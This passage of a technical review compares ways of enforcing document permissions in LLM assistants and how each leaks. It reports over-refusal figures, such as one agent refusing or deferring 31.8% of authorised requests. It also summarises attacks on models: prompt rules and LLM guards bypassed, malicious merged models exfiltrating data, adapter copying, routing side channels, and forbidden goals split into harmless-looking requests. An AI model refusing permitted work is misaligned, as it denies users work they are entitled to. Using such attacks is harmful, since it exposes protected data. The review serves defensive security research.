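Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes hard enforcement, which ordinary software carries out, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model's behaviour. Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement for rules that can be stated exactly, as ACLs can. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for prompts that ask a model to respect permissions. In one study that Baracaldo describes, a single attack method defeated access rules in the prompts of four AI agents and got past three systems that use language models as guards.

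Soft enforcement still has two uses in this scheme. It can cover rules that nobody can state exactly. For example, a company may not want its assistant to help staff guess who will lose their jobs, and no ACL can express that. It can also serve as an additional layer for when the hard control fails. Baracaldo considers a model trained to follow a policy better than an untrained one, but still only one layer, however well it performs.

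An extra layer is most valuable when the ACLs are wrong. If someone saves D2 in a folder open to all staff, filtered retrieval won't protect the salary bands, but a filter that recognises salary data might block nine in ten of the answers that would reveal them.

The benefit depends on the two layers failing for different reasons. A Chain-of-Authorization model trained on labels from the same folder would learn that the salary bands belong to "handbook" and would release them to Bob, just as the search software does. A filter that examines the content of answers doesn't depend on the folder. Baracaldo similarly advises against using a model to guard itself. Extra layers also block some legitimate requests.

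*No More, No Less* (2026) proposes another kind of layer, which restricts the computations a shared model may perform for each request. It argues that a shorter prompt doesn't remove knowledge from the weights, and that a separate model for every user costs too much. Restricting computations could reduce what Bob can reach, but it would replace separate adapters only if someone proved that the remaining computations contained nothing from D4.

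### Which designs meet the stricter standard

A strict test is non-interference, which requires that changing D4 has no effect at all on Bob's answers.

A model tuned under the all-documents rule passes, and so does filtered retrieval if it filters before ranking. Activate, Merge and Union pass if the company trains each adapter independently. SEQR and SecureLLM pass because they choose or combine adapters without using anything from groups the user isn't allowed to read. To pass, AC-LoRA has to switch off its hint about inaccessible information, FlexOlmo has to skip the last step of its router training, and LOCKET has to train its default adapter only on documents open to everyone. AdapterSwap fails narrowly because restricted documents influence its ranking.

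DOMBA and GRAM trade non-interference for shared learning, although DOMBA's bound covers every prompt. Tiered Language Models violate non-interference because Bob's public arrangement contains weights trained on restricted documents. The other designs violate it because they leave restricted material in the active weights or the prompt when Bob asks a question.

### Measured leakage from adapters, merging and routing

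A design that passes this test can still reveal information about its training data if someone steals an adapter file. Ran and colleagues measured what an adapter reveals to someone who also has the base model. They trained adapters for three models on three datasets and ran fifteen membership tests, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Against Llama-2, the best area under the curve was 0.775 for medical exam questions, 0.765 for news articles and 0.721 for assistant conversations. Of four defences, only two reduced the risk while keeping the model useful: dropout, which randomly disables parts of the adapter during training, and leaving some of the model's layers without an adapter.

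Combining weights can reduce extraction. Shi and colleagues recovered 1.6% of their mathematical documents from a model trained on those documents alone, compared with 0.7% from FlexOlmo. They consider these rates an upper limit for their datasets, because the mathematical dataset was the smallest and they trained the expert on it three times.

Merging is riskier when one of the parts comes from a stranger. The usual methods add each model's changes to the base model:

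θ(merged) = θ(base) + Σ λᵢτᵢ

Here τᵢ is the difference between model *i* and the base model, and λᵢ is its weight in the mixture. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a "phishing" model designed to let an attacker obtain private data from the merged model's chat responses alone. Merging the handbook and pay adapters for Charlie is safe if the company trained both itself, since he is allowed to read all the documents they were trained on. An adapter downloaded from the internet could make the merged model leak users' private data to an attacker.

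An employee might also copy an adapter without access to its file. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines training arrangements in which one company supplies the data and another owns the adapter. The data owner could use the model's internal vectors for 32 examples to build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Agreement was about 94% when the data owner had only the scores for each possible label and added its own sentences as extra queries. Charlie might try something similar before he leaves payroll, if the company's interface returned token scores. But the experiment measured agreement on simple labels, such as whether a review is positive, so it doesn't show that a copy would contain salaries.

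Routing can also leak information. *GATEBLEED* (2025) reports an attack that exploits how a processor powers its AI hardware up and down. In a model with two experts of different depths, the attack identified which expert was active with 100% accuracy on a test set of 300 sentences. Adapters of equal size would probably be harder to tell apart. A successful attack would reveal only which permission group a question concerned, but frequent use of the closure adapter could still give Bob a useful clue.

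Filtered retrieval can also leak restricted content through shared caches. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) warns that servers often save work by sharing cached results between requests that begin with the same text, and cites research in which this leaked prompts between users. Alice's prompt may contain passages from D4, so the company should keep separate caches for users with different permissions.

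*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that when each department had a separate model instance, no attack prompt obtained another department's data, as one would expect from full isolation. It treats stolen database credentials and shared logs as separate risks, which prompt attacks don't test.

### When a permitted document repeats a restricted fact

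The remaining leaks occur even when separation works as intended, because ACLs protect documents rather than the facts in them. Suppose the company wants to protect a senior engineer's pay of 71,000, but the handbook uses that figure, copied from D2, in an example about overtime. Bob may read the handbook, so the handbook adapter can give him the figure without the pay adapter. Replacing D2 wouldn't change the answer, so the system would still pass the non-interference test.

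Filtered retrieval is just as exposed to this leak and would probably quote the figure more accurately. Lee and Lee found the same weakness in a system for exchanging trade documents. When only the prompt told the model to protect certain fields, the protected values reached it in all 105 cases. When software removed those fields first, the values reached it in 0 of 105. In seven further cases, the values were outside the labelled fields, and they reached the model every time.

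A company can search its open documents for known secrets, but the search may miss paraphrases. If someone finds a secret repeated in the handbook, a company using filtered retrieval has to edit the handbook and update the index. A company using adapters also has to retrain the handbook adapter, which everybody uses.

### Conclusions from several permitted facts

Charlie isn't allowed to read D4, but he can read everything else. Suppose the handbook gives March as the end of the Leeds lease, and the pay round notes include no money for Leeds staff after that month. Charlie can work out from these that the office will close, and an assistant that has both documents can do it for him. Security specialists call this the mosaic effect.

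*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) separates two versions of the problem: inference, where one response is enough to deduce the hidden fact, and composition, where deducing it takes two or more. Checking each response separately will miss composition. *InferPriv* (2026) measures inference in assistants that write to other people on a user's behalf. A second model tries to infer a sensitive fact about the user from the assistant's reply alone. These inferences revealed substantially more than the replies disclosed directly. For example, if Alice's assistant told Bob to book a desk in York instead of Leeds from April, Bob might guess that the Leeds office was closing, even though the reply didn't mention it.

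*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the general problem of composition "genuinely unsolved". It cites an attack that succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios by splitting a forbidden goal into harmless-looking requests. A company can record which documents contributed to an answer or forbid particular combinations of documents. One monitor that tracks document contributions raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%.

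Other defences make the assistant less helpful. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests groups of AI agents that each hold part of a secret. When each agent considered what the questioner might be trying to learn, the group leaked less but gave noticeably worse ordinary answers. Having the agents consult one another gave a better balance between preventing leaks and answering well.

Filtered retrieval has the same leak and may make it worse, because it puts exact passages from both documents in one prompt. Separate adapters combine facts less well, which gives some accidental protection here. Under the all-documents rule, however, Charlie's conclusion isn't a violation. To prevent it, the company would have to add a rule about combinations or restrict the pay notes.

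### Refusals that reveal a document exists

A refusal that mentions the closure plan tells Bob that there is one, much as AC-LoRA's hint would. A vaguer refusal can be almost as informative. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that a plan exists. The assistant refuses 90% of such questions when there is a plan and 2% when there isn't. After a refusal, the chance that a plan exists is:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.70

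One refusal has raised Bob's estimate from 5% to 70%.

Some refusals reveal the protected value itself. Lee and Lee ran 895 attacks on models whose prompts contained a protected value. The value appeared in 52 of the final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted the value while declining to provide it. Li and colleagues count every refusal as a success, so their evaluation would miss such leaks.

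Learned authorisation is the most exposed design, because its training links refusals to restricted subjects. In Chain-of-Authorization, the intermediate steps also include the label the model predicts the question needs, so showing Bob those steps could reveal that a "closure" group exists. A system with separate adapters can answer Bob from the handbook instead of refusing, just as it would if D4 had never been written.

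Filtered retrieval avoids this leak if it treats forbidden documents as if they didn't exist. A message such as "three results hidden" would bring the leak back, and so would filtering after the search, since an unusually short list suggests that restricted passages were removed. The safest reply is identical whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist, but then Charlie, who may have a good reason to request access, won't know there is anything to ask for.

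### Errors in the ACL itself

An error in an ACL, such as Bob's name on D2's list, defeats every design that relies on ACLs, including filtered retrieval. Bhatt and colleagues point to Baaz, a 2010 system that detects such errors in access control settings.

A small change to a label can change who has access to data, even if the ACL stays the same. Lee and Lee made 90 edits to a data-sharing policy and its supporting files, and checked each edit against 344,512 possible requests. Six edits changed only how the system classified a field, such as the name of a shipment's recipient. All six changed who could see what, but a program that compared versions of the policy text detected none of them. Lee and Lee chose the edits to expose this weakness, so the results don't show how often it occurs. A company that assigns documents to permission groups by label should still review label changes as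 carefully as ACL changes.

Software can also rely on an outdated or incomplete record. In another of Lee and Lee's tests, a system that kept each permission decision for five seconds allowed 99 more requests after someone revoked access. A version that checked the sharing agreement, but not the separate register of revoked agreements, was still allowing requests when the test ended after 30 seconds.

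The designs differ most in how easily a company can repair the damage. With filtered retrieval, an administrator only has to correct D2's list and update the index. If the error put D2 into the handbook adapter's training data, Bob loses that adapter until the company trains a version without D2.

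## How usefulness is measured when access is restricted

A fair test has to measure both how well a system withholds restricted content and how well it answers authorized users, because nobody would use an assistant that kept D4 secret by refusing every question. Some published results combine the two measurements into one score or compare against an unsuitable baseline, and either can make a poor design look good.

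### Why one accuracy score misleads

Suppose a company tests three models on 100 authorised questions and 100 unauthorised ones. The first model refuses every question, and the second answers every question correctly. The third answers 80 of the authorised questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and refuses the other 15. It refuses 90 of the unauthorised questions and answers 10.

| Model | Authorised accuracy | False refusal rate | Rejection rate | Overall accuracy |
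|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Errs both ways | 80% | 15% | 90% | 85% |

Overall accuracy counts both correct answers to authorised questions and refusals of unauthorised ones. The first two models tie on this measure, even though one is useless to authorised users and the other protects no restricted information.

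A false refusal occurs when the model refuses a question that the user is entitled to have answered, and the false refusal rate is the share of authorised questions that it refuses. A wrong answer, such as giving Charlie an outdated salary band, is a separate problem because fixing it requires better knowledge, whereas fixing a false refusal requires a better permission check.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If a share *s* of them is unauthorised, A is authorised accuracy and R is the rejection rate, then:

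overall accuracy = (1 − s) · A + s · R

| Model | 5% unauthorised | 50% unauthorised | 90% unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Answers everything | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Errs both ways | 80.5% | 85% | 89% |

Employees mostly ask about their own work, so a test in which 5% of queries should be refused may be closest to ordinary use, and at that rate the model with no protection scores highest. Test sets often consist mostly of queries that should be refused. *ARBITER* (2025), which describes a filter for role-based access, uses 389 test queries, of which the system should allow 128, so refusing every query would score about 67%.

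Overall accuracy can also rise without any improvement in security. For one of their invented organisations, Almheiri and colleagues report 80% accuracy when Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to grant access and 87% when a small classifier did. Both let through 27% of unauthorised requests. The classifier was more accurate because it had a lower rate of false refusals, 5% compared with 15%.

One remedy is a score that is zero for both extremes, such as the harmonic mean, 2AR/(A + R), used in *MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026). It would give the three models in the example 0, 0 and 0.85. Zhang and Ma tested assistants that remember their owner's conversations and answer questions from other people. With realistic memory search, five open models revealed a protected fact in at most 19% of the cases where they should have withheld it. This is weak evidence of good privacy, because with one exception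 the same systems gave the correct answer in at most 3% of the cases where they should have shared it. Only 0.6% of the responses that withheld a protected fact were refusals on access grounds. Most of the others were "don't know", wrong or off-topic answers. When Zhang and Ma put the relevant conversations directly into the prompt, the models revealed the protected fact 75% to 99% of the time.

Even with a joint score, two systems can score the same but fail in different ways. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested current models as office agents that look up records and take actions such as paying an invoice. Each of the 100 tasks had an authorised and an unauthorised version, almost always with identical wording, and the agent had to consult company records to tell them apart. To pass, it had to finish the authorised version and do nothing forbidden in either. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 59.8%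 of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 59.3%, a statistical tie. Astra refused or put off 31.8% of authorised requests, compared with 7.3% for Neon. Neon never took a forbidden action, but in 34.3% of the unauthorised versions it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to.

The tie also depends on the mix of tasks. In 42 of the 100 tasks, reading certain records was itself restricted, and Astra passed 72.2% of these while Neon passed 10.3%. On the other 58, Astra passed 50.9% and Neon 94.8%. If only 20 of the 100 tasks had restricted reading, the same pass rates would put Neon ahead by 78% to 55%. A company choosing between the two should weight the results by how often its own staff make each kind of request.

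### What to compare a system with

An authorised accuracy of 71% means little until other models have answered the same questions. Suppose a company asks its system about pay, first as Charlie and then as Bob, and counts correct answers:

| Model | Charlie's pay questions | Bob's pay questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% |
| Trained on everything, no restrictions | 80% | 80% |
| Trained only on what the user may read | 74% | 22% |
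| System under test | 71% | 23% |

For Charlie, training added 51 percentage points over the base model. A model trained on everything would have gained 60 points, so the restrictions reduce the gain by 9 points and the system keeps 51/60, or 85%, of the possible gain.

Comparing the system with the model trained only on permitted documents helps explain the missing 9 points. Six are lost because the model never learns from other groups' documents, and only 3 are lost because of the system's design. This model is also the right reference for leakage. Bob's 23% doesn't suggest a leak, because a model not trained on the pay documents gets 22% from general knowledge and the handbook. If the system scored 40% for Bob, it would probably be leaking, even if it refused half his questions.

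This last reference takes a lot of compute because it requires a separate model for each set of permissions. Roland and colleagues trained such models to evaluate GRAM, but many researchers use only the other two references. Shaaban and Elmahallawy, for example, judge LOCKET's usefulness against unprotected models. Several systems also have their own measures: DDI and UGI for separate adapters, compute ratio for GRAM, and token exposure for DOMBA. None of these measures gives the share of an employee's questions that would get answered, so they don't provide a way to rank the systems.

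### Adapters and learned authorisation on the same questions

Li and colleagues compared Chain-of-Authorization with their own versions of Permissioned LLM and SudoLM. They also tested a fine-tuned model behind a separate classifier, which predicts what permission each question needs. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy for authorised users.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
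| Base model | 48.00% | 62.00% | 54.19% |
| Unrestricted fine-tuning | 68.16% | 69.49% | 89.49% |
| Chain-of-Authorization | 67.76% | 62.87% | 86.13% |
| Permissioned LLM | 65.17% | 67.00% | 53.90% |
| Fine-tuned model with classifier | 67.48% | 55.50% | not reported |
| SudoLM | 24.35% | 14.42% | 14.76% |

On WMDP, the weapons-related questions, Chain-of-Authorization kept 98% of the gain from unrestricted fine-tuning and the adapters kept 85%. The difference is about 19 questions out of more than 700, small enough to be partly luck. SudoLM scored near chance, probably because of the training problem already mentioned.

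With Llama, the adapters did better than Chain-of-Authorization on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Chain-of-Authorization scored 62.87%, which kept only 12% of the gain from the base model's 62.00% to 69.49%. The adapters kept 67%. On the other two models, Chain-of-Authorization was ahead by 0.35 and 2 points.

False refusals may explain much of Chain-of-Authorization's loss on MMLU. The table doesn't separate refusals from other wrong answers, but the classifier results are indirect evidence. Adding the classifier to a fine-tuned model lowered the score by less than a point on WMDP, which has three permission labels, and by 14 points on MMLU, which has 57. The classifier probably chose the wrong subject for many questions and blocked authorised users. Chain-of-Authorization also has to choose a subject before it answers. The adapter design didn't have to, because each authorised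 user held only the permission that the question needed, so the software had only one adapter to load. A manager with access to 60 groups would make the test harder for both designs.

SQuAD tests reading comprehension, with passages supplied in the prompt. The comparison on this test is unfair to adapters because Li and colleagues didn't train any for it. Their "Permissioned LLM" was the base model with only permitted passages in its prompt. It scored 53.90% on Llama, against 54.19% for the base model, and exactly matched it on the other two models. Chain-of-Authorization had trained on SQuAD examples, so the 32-point gap mostly measures the effect of training on the task. A fairer baseline would be a model fine-tuned on SQuAD and given only permitted passages, which might well match the 89.49% of unrestricted fine-tuning.

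For users with no permissions, Li and colleagues ran the base model, which gets 48% on WMDP without having seen any of the restricted training data. They say this high accuracy shows that the adapters don't completely block leakage, but the correct answers came from general knowledge. The comparison also counts the adapters' near-zero rejection rate against them, although they weren't trained to refuse. The 48% might matter to a company trying to keep dangerous knowledge from the public, but not to one protecting its salary bands, which the base model has never seen.

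### How well models judge permissions

Learned authorisation works only if a model can apply permissions correctly. OrgAccess tests this by giving a model an invented workplace request and the user's permissions, and having it choose full access, partial access or rejection. In the benchmark's original tests, GPT-4.1 had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.86 for the three decisions when a request involved one permission, but only 0.25 to 0.27 when it involved five. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three decisions are about equally common. Scores below that suggest the model was following a different rule from the answer key, or parts of the key are wrong.

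Klisura and colleagues reran OrgAccess with GPT-4o-mini. The model's average F1 across the three decisions was 0.29 with one permission and 0.20 with five. When it planned the access first and then checked the plan in a second step, these scores rose to 0.38 and 0.25. In the original tests, the same model had scored above 0.6 with one permission, and models generally chose partial access too often. In the new tests, without the second step, GPT-4o-mini rarely chose partial access and rejected too often. Different prompts probably caused these differences, so a low OrgAccess score may be due to the prompt as much as to the model.

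The main experiment in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura et al., EACL 2026) has a more reliable answer key. It used two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, with four roles for each database. One role could read everything, and the others could read only some tables or columns. A program checked whether each role's permissions covered each question.

A model can refuse accurately and still get few queries right. On BIRD, untuned Mistral-7B reached a refusal F1 of 0.816 when GPT-4o-mini checked its queries, but only 10% of its queries returned the right result. After fine-tuning, and with no checker, its refusal F1 was 0.663 and 34% of its queries returned the right result. The untuned model's refusal F1 also depended on the checker, falling to 0.654 when the model checked its own queries.

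Refusal F1 also rewards refusing everything. The precision and recall figures imply that 36% to 39% of the BIRD questions were unauthorised. A model that refused every question would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.38 and an F1 of 0.55, the same F1 as the fine-tuned Mistral on long policies.

False refusals also seem to explain the 33% leakage rate that Klisura and colleagues report for long policies when one copy of GPT-4o-mini wrote the query and another checked it. They define leakage as wrongly permitting unauthorised questions, but this system refused 97.4% of those questions, so it can have permitted only 2.6%. If 39% of the questions were unauthorised, its precision of 0.534 means that it wrongly refused more than half of the authorised questions, and these refusals made up a third of all questions. The other GPT results in the same table also fit this reading.

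*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) covers restrictions on what the recipient of a message may learn. In its 125 workplace cases, an agent searches its user's emails, chats and files, then writes to someone. Each case normally has four items the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't learn. The table shows four of the nine models tested.

| Model | Needed items conveyed | Sensitive items revealed | Cases with any sensitive item revealed |
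|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.1% | 6.1% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 11.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| Grok-3 | 95.0% | 26.7% | 50.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears safest, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Across all the models, those that conveyed more of the needed information also tended to reveal more sensitive information, but the correlation was only 0.40. Grok-3 conveyed about as much as GPT-4.1 but revealed something sensitive in twice as many cases, so an agent can be as useful as Grok-3 and leak less often.

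When the prompt told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of cases with a leak fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed items conveyed also fell, from 93% to 81%. When users named the sources to consult without filtering out the sensitive ones, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled and the agent conveyed less of what was needed. An ACL check on the user wouldn't help in these cases, because the user is allowed to read all the material. Checking the recipient's rights as well, as Bhatt and colleagues propose, would help only where a whole document is off limits, but in *CI-Work* one meeting transcript can mix sensitive details with harmless ones.

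These models are older than the ones Zhao and Lin tested. Zhao and Lin's results suggest that newer models can apply a rule once they know which rule matters. In a separate set of tasks that restricted reading, four models passed between 31% and 86% without help, and all four passed at least 97% when the prompt named the checks to make but not their results. The small open models that Zhang and Ma tested did much worse with even more help, revealing the protected fact in 71% to 99% of cases when the prompt stated that access was denied.

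### The comparison that is still missing

A company can't tell from any of these experiments whether to use filtered retrieval, separate adapters or learned authorisation. To find out, researchers would have to test all three on one document collection with real ACLs, using the same base model, users and questions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

Li and colleagues came closest, but they used exam subjects and document titles as permission labels and gave the filtered passages to an untuned model. Klisura and colleagues compared prompting, checking and fine-tuning under invented policies, but they tested neither document retrieval nor a separate adapter for each permission group. Sun and colleagues compared Permit only with prompts and another method that steers activations. *ENTLORE* (2026) has much of the right structure. Several search systems answer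 its 907 questions from the same collection of 2,341 documents. It also includes a model that sees no documents as a lower reference point and one that receives the correct documents as an upper one. But it doesn't appear to give different users different permissions.

A fair test would need at least four kinds of authorised question:

1. Single facts, such as a salary band, where retrieval should do well.
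2. Tasks that depend on patterns across many documents, such as drafting a contract in the legal department's style, where fine-tuning should help most.
3. Questions that need documents from two permission groups.
4. Ordinary questions from people with many permissions, to show whether extra rights confuse the system.

The unauthorised questions should include indirect ones, like Bob's request for help with a job advertisement. Researchers should check the answers for restricted facts, including paraphrased ones, instead of counting refusals, which would make an adapter system that gives Bob a harmless answer from the handbook look worse than a model that refuses. They should also report wrong answers and false refusals separately for each kind of question, so that a company can weight the results by its own mix of questions. Halfway through the test, they could withdraw some permissions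 and record how long each system takes to comply and what the change costs.

The set of unauthorised questions would have to be large. If a system leaks nothing in 100 independent attempts, its true leakage rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a leak. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of question in the test.

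The main obstacle is the data, because companies usually can't share their documents for research, as *ARBITER* notes. A company could run the test privately and publish only the totals. The Enron emails might work as a public substitute, because each message's sender and recipients can serve as the list of people allowed to read it. Base models have probably seen those emails already, so researchers would need to replace names, figures and dates with invented ones before training.
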